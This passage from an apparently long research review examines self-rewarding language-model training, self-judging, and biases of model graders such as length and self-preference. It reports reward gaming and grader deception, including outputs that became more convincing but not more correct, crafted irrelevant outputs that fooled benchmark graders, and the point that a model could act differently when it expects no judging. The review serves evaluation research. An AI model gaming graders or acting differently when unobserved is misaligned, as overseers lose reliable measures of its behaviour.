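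Some newer methods keep the vote but check its result. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to correct popular wrong answers before the model learns from them. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer, and a proof check determines whether that answer is rewarded.

The DeepSeek generator tended to approve its own flawed proofs. This is evidence against self-judgment, because the model had an explicit chance to find the errors and another judge found them easily. However, the model judged each proof in the same response in which it wrote it, so a separate judging prompt might have worked better. The base Qwen model also judged poorly with one of the Countdown prompts, though this may reflect trouble following instructions more than trouble with arithmetic.

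The temporary fall in reward accuracy on Countdown is harder to interpret. The model may have become a worse judge, or it may have started writing the kind of wrong expressions it had always tended to accept. The swap test described earlier, in which the trained model judges old, labelled answers, would distinguish the two. Only a drop in accuracy on those answers would mean that the model had become a worse judge, though a developer would have to fix the problem in either case.

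## Self-rewarding training for helpfulness and harmlessness

No program can check travel advice or a letter of condolence the way it can check a Countdown expression. Several different answers may be good, so coverage has no clear meaning, and the judge's verdict becomes a preference for one answer over another. Researchers evaluate such a judge by how often it ranks answers as people do, and the trained model by how often a person or another language model chooses its answers over a competing model's.

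### One model in both roles

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B to answer requests and to judge its own answers. To teach it to answer, they started with 3,200 highly ranked human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. To teach it to judge, they started with 1,630 examples based on people's rankings of answers in that collection. The rankings came without explanations, so an early version of the model wrote justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

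After this seed training, the model wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer three times, giving one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO, unless the scores were equal. The first self-rewarded round used 3,964 pairs. The updated model then wrote and judged new answers, which supplied 6,942 pairs for a second round.

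| | Seed data only | One self-rewarded round | Two self-rewarded rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 instructions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may have raised the win rate, since graders like GPT-4 tend to favour long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same order of improvement.

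The model improved much less as a judge than as a writer. Before training on any examples of judging, it ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time. Training on the human-based examples raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarded rounds added another 3.0. The test answers also came from people, so the figures don't show how well the model ranked its own answers, which are probably more alike and harder to tell apart.

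Training did not improve results in AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning categories, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. Their seed requests also contained few reasoning problems, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the method could do with more suitable requests.

A separate chat model wrote the new requests, and Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), many methods for self-trained judges also depend on outside help, in the form of supervised starting data, human-written prompts or a judging format that people defined.

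### Training the judge as well

DPO on answers does not directly train the model to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added this training by having the model assess its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers per request and judged each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model then compared its written judgments in pairs and chose the one that applied the scoring rules more accurately. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair for training the model to judge.

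To limit the growth in answer length, they also chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score as the preferred one, and the longest among those near the bottom as the rejected one. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if length did not influence the grader.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) |
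| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After human-based judging examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Four rounds, training only the author | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Four rounds, training the judge in the first two | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Most of the gain came without training the judge. Judge training added 3.9 points on AlpacaEval, but nearly all of that appeared in the fourth round, when the methods with and without judge training also used different settings for the length rule. It added 1.8 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

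Measurements of the judge itself are even less encouraging. On 170 pairs of answers from the original model, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% without judge training and 50% for guessing. When each judge instead picked its own best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the order about 64.5% of the time, with or without judge training. Pairs like these are used to train the model to write answers, so by the last round judge training had made no visible difference to that data. It had raised agreement in earlier rounds, by as much as 6.7 points in the second.

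The model's assessments of judgments also drifted. After one round, it preferred whichever judgment gave the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving less room to separate good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after two rounds and list its growing bias toward the first judgment shown as one obstacle to further improvement.

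### Two signals inside one model

The preferences of a model trained with DPO can also be inferred from the probabilities it assigns to answers, without a judging prompt. If training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, the model has in effect learned to favour it. Comparing the size of this change for two answers gives an implicit preference between them.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared this signal with the written verdicts of Mistral-7B during self-rewarding training. The two disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, as often as two coin tosses would. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are a and b, they agree with probability

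$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Two signals that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pairs. Agreement on only half suggests that at least one of them was close to guessing. In RewardBench, a test set for judges, the base model's written verdicts were right on about 50% of the answer pairs they could rank, compared with 60% for the version already trained as an assistant.

With labels this poor, a rising win rate can be misleading. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the assistant version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers also became 85% longer on average. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after one round, then fell to 24.0%.

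The fix trains the two signals to agree and uses only the pairs on which they agree. It also averages verdicts over two prompts and both answer orders, and penalises length. For the base model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds, compared with 15.9% when a separate reward model chose the pairs.

As with the combined filters on GSM8K, requiring the two signals to agree helps less when they share errors, and training them to agree could make them share more. Zhou and colleagues found that on RewardBench, labels were more accurate for pairs on which the signals agreed. This is better evidence that requiring agreement helps than the agreement itself.

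### Judging one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model judge its mathematical reasoning by comparing single steps instead of scoring whole answers. The model proposes six versions of the next step, compares them in pairs and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst versions form a preference pair for DPO.

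Over three rounds of self-rewarded training with step-level scores, Qwen2.5-Math-72B's average accuracy on six test sets rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With scores for whole answers instead, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. But about four fifths of the step-level gain came from two competition sets with 70 questions in total, where the model got eight more right. It gained about one point each on GSM8K and MATH.

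The judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 95.6% both before and after the three rounds of self-rewarding. That accuracy came from training on 4,167 judgments written by OpenAI's o1 and filtered for agreement with a reward model, which had learned from labelled solution steps. The untrained model, shown three examples, scored 73.4%. So the model learned from its own good judgments, but outside models had supplied most of its judging skill.

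The judge could also still improve answers after training. Having it choose among six versions of each step at answering time added 2.3 points before the self-rewarded rounds and 1.8 points afterwards.

### Shrinking differences between good and bad answers

A model learns little from comparing its best and worst answers if they are nearly the same, even when the judge is accurate. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tracked Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, using GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of them grew more alike.

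The DPO gradient shows why this slows learning. Writing r̂ for the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, one pair contributes

$$-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the change that would make the preferred answer more likely minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. These changes nearly cancel when the two answers are paraphrases of each other. The paper proves that the bracket's size is at most proportional to the distance between the two answers' representations.

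The fix keeps old, bad answers in the training data. The current model scores seven of its own answers and seven from the model before self-rewarding, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer, which is paired with a preferred one. A trial round of training on these pairs produces a temporary model, whose best answer replaces the preferred answer if the current model scores it higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

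With about the same computation, the full method raised the best length-controlled win rate from 19.9% to 27.9%. Using old rejected answers without the temporary model gave 25.7%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the full method raised the win rate only from 35.6% to 38.7%.

This success does not depend entirely on the model's judgment. When the rejected answer comes from an older, weaker model, the judge would often label the pair correctly even if it only recognised the older style. The method is useful for training, but it makes the judge's task easier and gives little evidence that the judge has improved.

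Replacing the self-judge with a separate model gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter judge produced better models than self-judgment did, with or without their repair, while a 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the self-judge. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, a 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse in the first round than the 8-billion-parameter model's own judgments, possibly because it favoured longer responses.

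### When the judge stops keeping up

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied how long a judge remains useful as the model it scores changes. They trained one model to invent difficult requests and another to answer them, with a separate reward model as the judge. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds. When they retrained the judge after each round, scores kept rising through all ten rounds. The final average on three open-ended test sets was 20.8 with the retrained judge and 16.4 with the frozen one.

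The retraining labels were based on how each response was produced, not on the judge's own scores, which could have reinforced its biases. In one kind of pair, the preferred response came from the answering model and the other from the model that invents requests. In the second kind, the preferred response was assembled from solved subtasks and the other was written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the labels and agreed with 88% of the first kind in the opening round and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21% of the second kind at first, but with 70–80% in later rounds, when the model could solve the subtasks reliably.

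Chu and colleagues say the plateau occurred because the model generating the answers had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The model's answers may also have moved away from the kind the judge was trained on. Retraining the judge would help in either case. Because the judge was a separate model already trained on preference data, the experiment supports updating judges but doesn't show that a model can update its own judge.

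A model can learn to judge better with little human labelling, although the gains shrink after the first round of training. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images. The judge improved by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and trains a model to write grading criteria for each question, rewarding criteria that help the judge rank pairs of answers correctly.

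Self-judgment can also make a model worse over time. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learned on the job for 14 days and took a daily exam. By day 7, runs with self-judgment averaged 55 and runs with the true reward averaged 62. By day 14, every run that relied on self-judgment, with or without the user's opinion, had fallen below its day-7 score, while the runs with the true reward held steady. Five runs that combined self-judgment with the user's opinion continued for a year and ended at an average score of 5, below their starting level of 15.

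The paper attributes the decline to the outputs the judge accepted for training. The pattern is consistent with a judge that repeatedly approves the same mistakes, though there were only four or five runs per condition. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more direct case on GSM8K, where self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.

### Recognising a harmful reply

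A preference judge can also assess whether a reply is harmful. A model that has learned to follow every instruction may help with a harmful request, yet identify its reply as harmful when asked. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this ability to train an assistant without human labels for harm. People still wrote the principles that defined harm, and the assistant's helpfulness training still used human feedback.

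In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it answers that using the neighbour's wifi would invade their privacy and might be illegal. Next, they prompt it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. They repeat the critique and rewrite four times per request, drawing one of 16 principles each time, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewrites and some ordinary helpful answers.

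A separate preference model, trained on human labels, scored the rewrites as less harmful after each repetition. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm.

This stage is weak evidence that a model can judge its own replies, because the critique prompt assumes that the reply is harmful. A model could write a safer reply just because the last prompt asked for one, much as a model judging a solution to a math problem can solve the problem again without checking that solution. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues also found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

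In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies, and a feedback model selects the one that better satisfies a principle, such as being less harmful. These choices supplied 182,831 comparisons for training a new preference model, alongside 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

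The replies and the feedback came from different models. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model, or the helpful-only model when the researchers wanted it to reason before choosing. The result is therefore more about feedback from related models than about strict self-judgment.

Reasoned verdicts came with extreme probabilities, and the assistant learned to give extreme responses. A preference model fitted to a label with probability q learns a score difference of

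$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A label of 99% sets a target difference of 4.6, while one of 60% sets a target of only 0.4. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% kept the direction of each preference and gave better behaviour.

Crowdworkers evaluated the models by talking with two at once and choosing the better reply at each turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The assistants trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human harm labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. The instructions somewhat favoured the assistants trained on AI feedback, because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal if both were harmless, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

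With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh toward users who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance, such as telling them that they were valued and cared for. The preference model evidently scored such replies highly, although they went beyond what the researchers wanted.

### Judges of the same size and the same checkpoint

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) varied how closely the judge was related to the model being trained, which was always PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three sizes they used. People rated the results by choosing between answers or by marking each reply as harmless or harmful.

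| Task | Judge | Result with AI feedback | Result with human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless dialogue | Much larger model | 88% of replies harmless | 76% of replies harmless |
| Summaries | Same size, different fine-tuning | Preferred to the starting model 68% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Same checkpoint as the starting model | Preferred to the starting model 66% of the time | 64% |

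Training raised the share of harmless replies in the dialogue test from 64% to 88%. But the judgments used for training came from a much larger model, PaLM 2 L, so the small model may have gained knowledge of harm that it lacked. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the harm test using a judge of the same size as the small model, or using the same checkpoint as the judge.

Only the helpfulness experiment uses self-judgment in the strict sense. A frozen copy of the starting model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the expected rating served directly as the reward. The trained model beat the starting model in about two comparisons for every one it lost. The judge did not change during training, so the gain must have come from preferences the starting model could already express as ratings.

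The summary experiment shows that a judge may not need to be very accurate. The same-size judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Like the randomly flipped labels in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, independent errors would only weaken the training signal, here to about a quarter of its full strength, but a shared bias could change its direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort the training objective.

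Later work on self-rewarding training adds little evidence about harmlessness or honesty. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, though they suggest that a judge that improves over the rounds might catch harder cases of harm. The closest test of honesty in these experiments was TruthfulQA, where ordinary self-rewarding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.5% to at most 51.9%, and the version with old rejected answers reached 54.4%. A model can score higher on TruthfulQA by knowing more facts, so even the larger gain may not mean that it became more willing to say what it knows.

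### Applying a standard and pursuing it

When a model's own verdicts make its replies less harmful or more helpful, the model must already have had usable knowledge of the stated standard that its ordinary replies did not express. The prompt for a verdict names a principle for the model to apply, which can bring out knowledge that an ordinary request for help leaves unused. Training then makes the model more likely to use that knowledge without being reminded of the principle.

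In Constitutional AI, the researchers chose the standard for judging replies, so the model's verdicts don't show what it would pursue itself. Many of the verdicts came from a pretrained model, which had not been trained to avoid harm and would continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. If the prompt had asked for the more harmful reply, the model could have picked it using the same ability to tell harmful replies from harmless ones.

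How a model behaves after training is better evidence of what training changed, but it covers only the situations tested. Crowdworkers compared replies in conversation, where the assistant could do harm only through what it wrote. A model could apply the principles consistently in conversation and still act differently when it had tools, a competing goal or no reason to expect its output to be judged.

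## When language models also grade the result

After training a model on its own preferences, a researcher still has to find out whether its answers improved. For open-ended requests, the usual measure is the win rate, which is how often another language model prefers the model's answers. If that grader favors the same features as the judge that selected the training data, the win rate rises whenever selection adds more of those features, even if they don't help the reader. The reported gain may then reflect little more than the preferences that the grader and the judge share.

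### Two judges that both like length

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and half are long, with no connection between the two. The self-judge reads four answers to each request and picks a long one whenever there is one. A second model then compares the chosen answer with a fixed competitor's, and prefers the chosen answer this often:

| | Long | Short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 80% | 50% |
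| Bad | 60% | 30% |

This grader responds to quality, but it responds more to length. Being good rather than bad raises an answer's win rate by 20 percentage points at the same length, while being long rather than short raises it by 30. Before selection, the win rate is 55%, the average of the four cells. A pool of four contains a long answer 94% of the time, so selecting for length raises the win rate to 68%. The share of good answers stays at 50% because the self-judge did not select for quality.

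Comparing answers of equal length would reveal the problem, because long answers win 70% of the time and short ones 40%, both before and after selection.

### The checks in a self-rewarding experiment

Yuan and colleagues used three kinds of evaluator besides the self-rewarding model itself. One was GPT-4, which compared successive versions of the model on 256 test requests. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if its two judgments conflicted. The version from the second self-rewarded round won 47.7% of its comparisons with the version from the first and lost 12.5%.

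GPT-4's verdicts show that the gain wasn't only in the model's own scores, and swapping the order of the answers guards against a preference for the first one. But the verdicts can't rule out a stylistic bias shared by both models. The model's judging prompt reserved one of its five points for answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" that were also comprehensive and well organised. GPT-4 is also an AI assistant and may well favour the same style.

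The researchers decided when to stop training partly by having Claude 2 compare checkpoints 200 steps apart on 253 other requests. This kept them from stopping at whichever checkpoint GPT-4 happened to score highest, but it added a second round of selection by a model's preferences. If Claude 2 and GPT-4 favor the same style, GPT-4 was grading a checkpoint chosen partly for that style.

Three of the researchers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority decided. Their verdicts make it unlikely that the improvement appears only when language models do the grading. But with 50 requests, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The judges could also see how long each answer was, and people, like language models, may favour long answers.

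Accuracy did not improve, however, on tests with answer keys. Over the two self-rewarded rounds, it fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, and it stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is evidence against a general improvement in knowledge or reasoning, but such tests are weak evidence of whether an answer is helpful. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for both the reward and the final evaluation needs deeper analysis, even when the models are different.

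### Preference for one's own writing

If a model overrates all its own writing by the same amount, the bias can't affect its choice among its own answers. The bias matters when a grader compares different models. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, so such a bias in GPT-4 as the grader would probably have lowered the self-rewarding model's win rate.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then picked the better of two summaries. In a separate test, it tried to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and the models tended to prefer their own. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly in line with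 their ability to recognise them.

To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, the researchers labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. The causal link is therefore plausible but not established. The models may also have preferred some of their own summaries because those summaries were better.

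An answer key can help distinguish between the two explanations. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On MATH-500 problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

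Even the second figure may not reflect a judge's bias toward its own work, because a model that has failed a problem is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

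Some self-preference remained on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. But on the news summaries, where GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less favourable to their own inferior summaries than to those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar correction. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections among ten judges, but nearly every other judge rated those selections highly too.

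The evidence that models favor answers from their own family is stronger. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no judge assessing its own answers. They compared different judges on the same answers so that differences in answer quality would not affect the comparison. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. The average advantage for answers from the judge's own family was 6.7 percentage points, and it remained after controlling for answer length and the verdicts of blinded human raters.

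Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, token by token, and accounting for this cut the family effect by 61%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favoured models that behaved like them, even after controlling for accuracy. A preference for predictable text could affect which of its own answers a model chooses, whereas a uniform preference for its own writing would not. A similar grader would then favour the chosen answer too.

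Training can also carry one model's style into another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as graders. In the most extreme pairing, GPT-4o and Gemini, a student's win rate under the grader that had written its training answers was on average 37% above the mean of its win rates under the two graders. The effect would be about this large if a student won 55% of comparisons under that grader and 25% under the other.

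The effect was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but those two graders may still have been biased. The measure depends on the difference between two graders, so it would also be zero if both had the same preferences.

### Preference for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

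Their correction fits a statistical model to the grader's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the quality of the evaluated model relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction. The constants φ and ψ set how much length and difficulty matter for that model. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

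Two entries on the leaderboard suggest how much of the gain from selection remains after correcting for answer length. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the win rate of a system called Samba-CoE by 5.2 points, from 21.8% to 27.0%. After length correction, the gain was 3.9 points. The correction lowered the win rate of another best-of-16 system, which wrote much longer answers, from 34.9% to 30.0%, and moved it down eight places. A separate model may have done the selecting in either case, so these results may not be due to self-judgment.

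Studies from 2026 disagree about how much verbosity bias still matters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias of about 0.01 or less in all 21 its judges, but warns against generalising beyond its one set of questions and one judging prompt. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that all five of its judges, models from that year, still had a verbosity bias, though position bias had almost disappeared. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured answers padded with extra text, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was neutral.

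All of the judges in that last study usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, as they should. Length can reflect real content, so correcting for length bias may also remove some real improvement. The bias varies in size and direction, so a developer has to test the particular grader.

Correcting for length also doesn't ensure that an answer addresses the request. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same irrelevant output for every instruction and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They designed the output to deceive the grader, so the result doesn't show that ordinary self-training would produce such outputs. Zhou cites 2025 work in which trivial pieces of text still led strong judges to accept wrong answers.

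### Why agreement with people is not enough

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. This is good evidence that model graders are useful for comparing ordinary answers, but weaker evidence that they are useful for comparing answers a similar judge has already selected.

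A grader's disagreements with people bias the result when they favour one model. Suppose people prefer a model trained on selected answers and another model equally often, and a grader agrees with them on 80% of comparisons. If the disagreements are random, the trained model also wins 50% of the grader's comparisons. If they all favour the trained model, it wins 70%.

Selection can push the disagreements in one direction because it picks answers that score highly, including those the judge overrates. In one of Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. It approved about 47% of the programs when there was one per problem, and about 88% when it picked its top-rated program from 16. The share that passed the hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

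In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, self-judged training raised the approval rate while accuracy stayed flat, and using a different grader would not have solved the problem. A Gemma judge not used in the training accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before one round of training and 92% after it. A Llama judge accepted 48% before and 57% after. Even a rule requiring approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

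These numbers come from a deliberately difficult setting in which Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning. This kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that could become more convincing. With ordinary reasoning, accuracy was 76–88%, and the approval rate was only 9 to 13 points higher.

High agreement can also come from easy comparisons. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing its highest-scored answer out of four captured 21% of the improvement available from perfect selection. With two answers to choose from, comparing them directly captured 61% of the possible improvement and scoring them separately captured 21%, so separate scoring was part of the problem.

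People's preferences are not a perfect standard either. AlpacaEval originally did not control for length because people showed a similar length bias in the data its developers had analysed. A grader that reproduces such a bias will agree with people more often without being a better judge of quality.

### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it helps rule out | What can still inflate the gain |
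| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key or hidden tests | A taste shared by judge and grader | Better formatting, or gaps in the tests |
| Blind human raters | A gain that only models perceive | People's own biases, small samples |
| Grader from another family | Familiarity with one family's text | Tastes common to most models |
| Length matching | A gain due to length alone | Lists, tone and other matters of style |
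| Grader never used in selection | Training fitted to that grader's quirks | Quirks it shares with the selecting judge |

An answer key is the strongest control where one exists, provided that the grading ignores changes in format.

Keeping a grader out of selection is easy, but it doesn't make the grader independent. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained small models with rewards from either a Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B and used GPT-OSS-120B only for the final evaluation. That final grader is from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. Choosing a grader from another family would remove this overlap, but not the preferences that most models share.

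Adding more graders has the same limit, because they can share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how verbose a model's responses were correlated at 0.87 with the actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

Human checks of a grader are most informative when they cover the trained model's own outputs. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the researchers rated 150 responses for harmful behaviour without knowing which of 11 models or which stage of training each came from. The grader's agreement with them was 0.786 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.807 among the researchers themselves. Checking only the untrained model's answers could have missed a bias that appeared during training.

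Human ratings sometimes support the model graders. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. Blinded human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. The human raters declared more ties, but with ties excluded, they favoured the trained model about as often as the judges did. The raters were not experts and the test was small, so the result is better evidence that the model improved than of how much it improved.

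### Which self-selection gains survive

The best-supported gains from self-selection were measured with answer keys or tests, so they don't depend on a grader's preferences. They include Zhao and colleagues' improvement over the majority vote on LiveBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's selection among its own software patches by pairwise comparison, and Lee and Liang's filtered training in mathematics. The reservations about multiple settings and formatting still apply to the training gains.

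People judged PaLM 2 XS more helpful after it was trained on ratings from a frozen copy of itself. This is the best-supported result for helpfulness because the human judgments rule out a gain visible only to other models, though people may have responded partly to style.

The gain from Yuan and colleagues' method is less certain. The researchers also found an improvement when they compared answers blind, but its size is in doubt because the answers also became much longer. When later researchers applied ordinary self-rewarding to an assistant version of Mistral-7B, correcting for length removed nearly all of the final gain.

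The evidence for Meta-Rewarding is stronger, since most of its gain remained after correcting for length. But GPT-4 was the grader, and the correction doesn't remove any other preference it shares with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A blind comparison by people, using answers of similar length, would better test how much the answers had improved.
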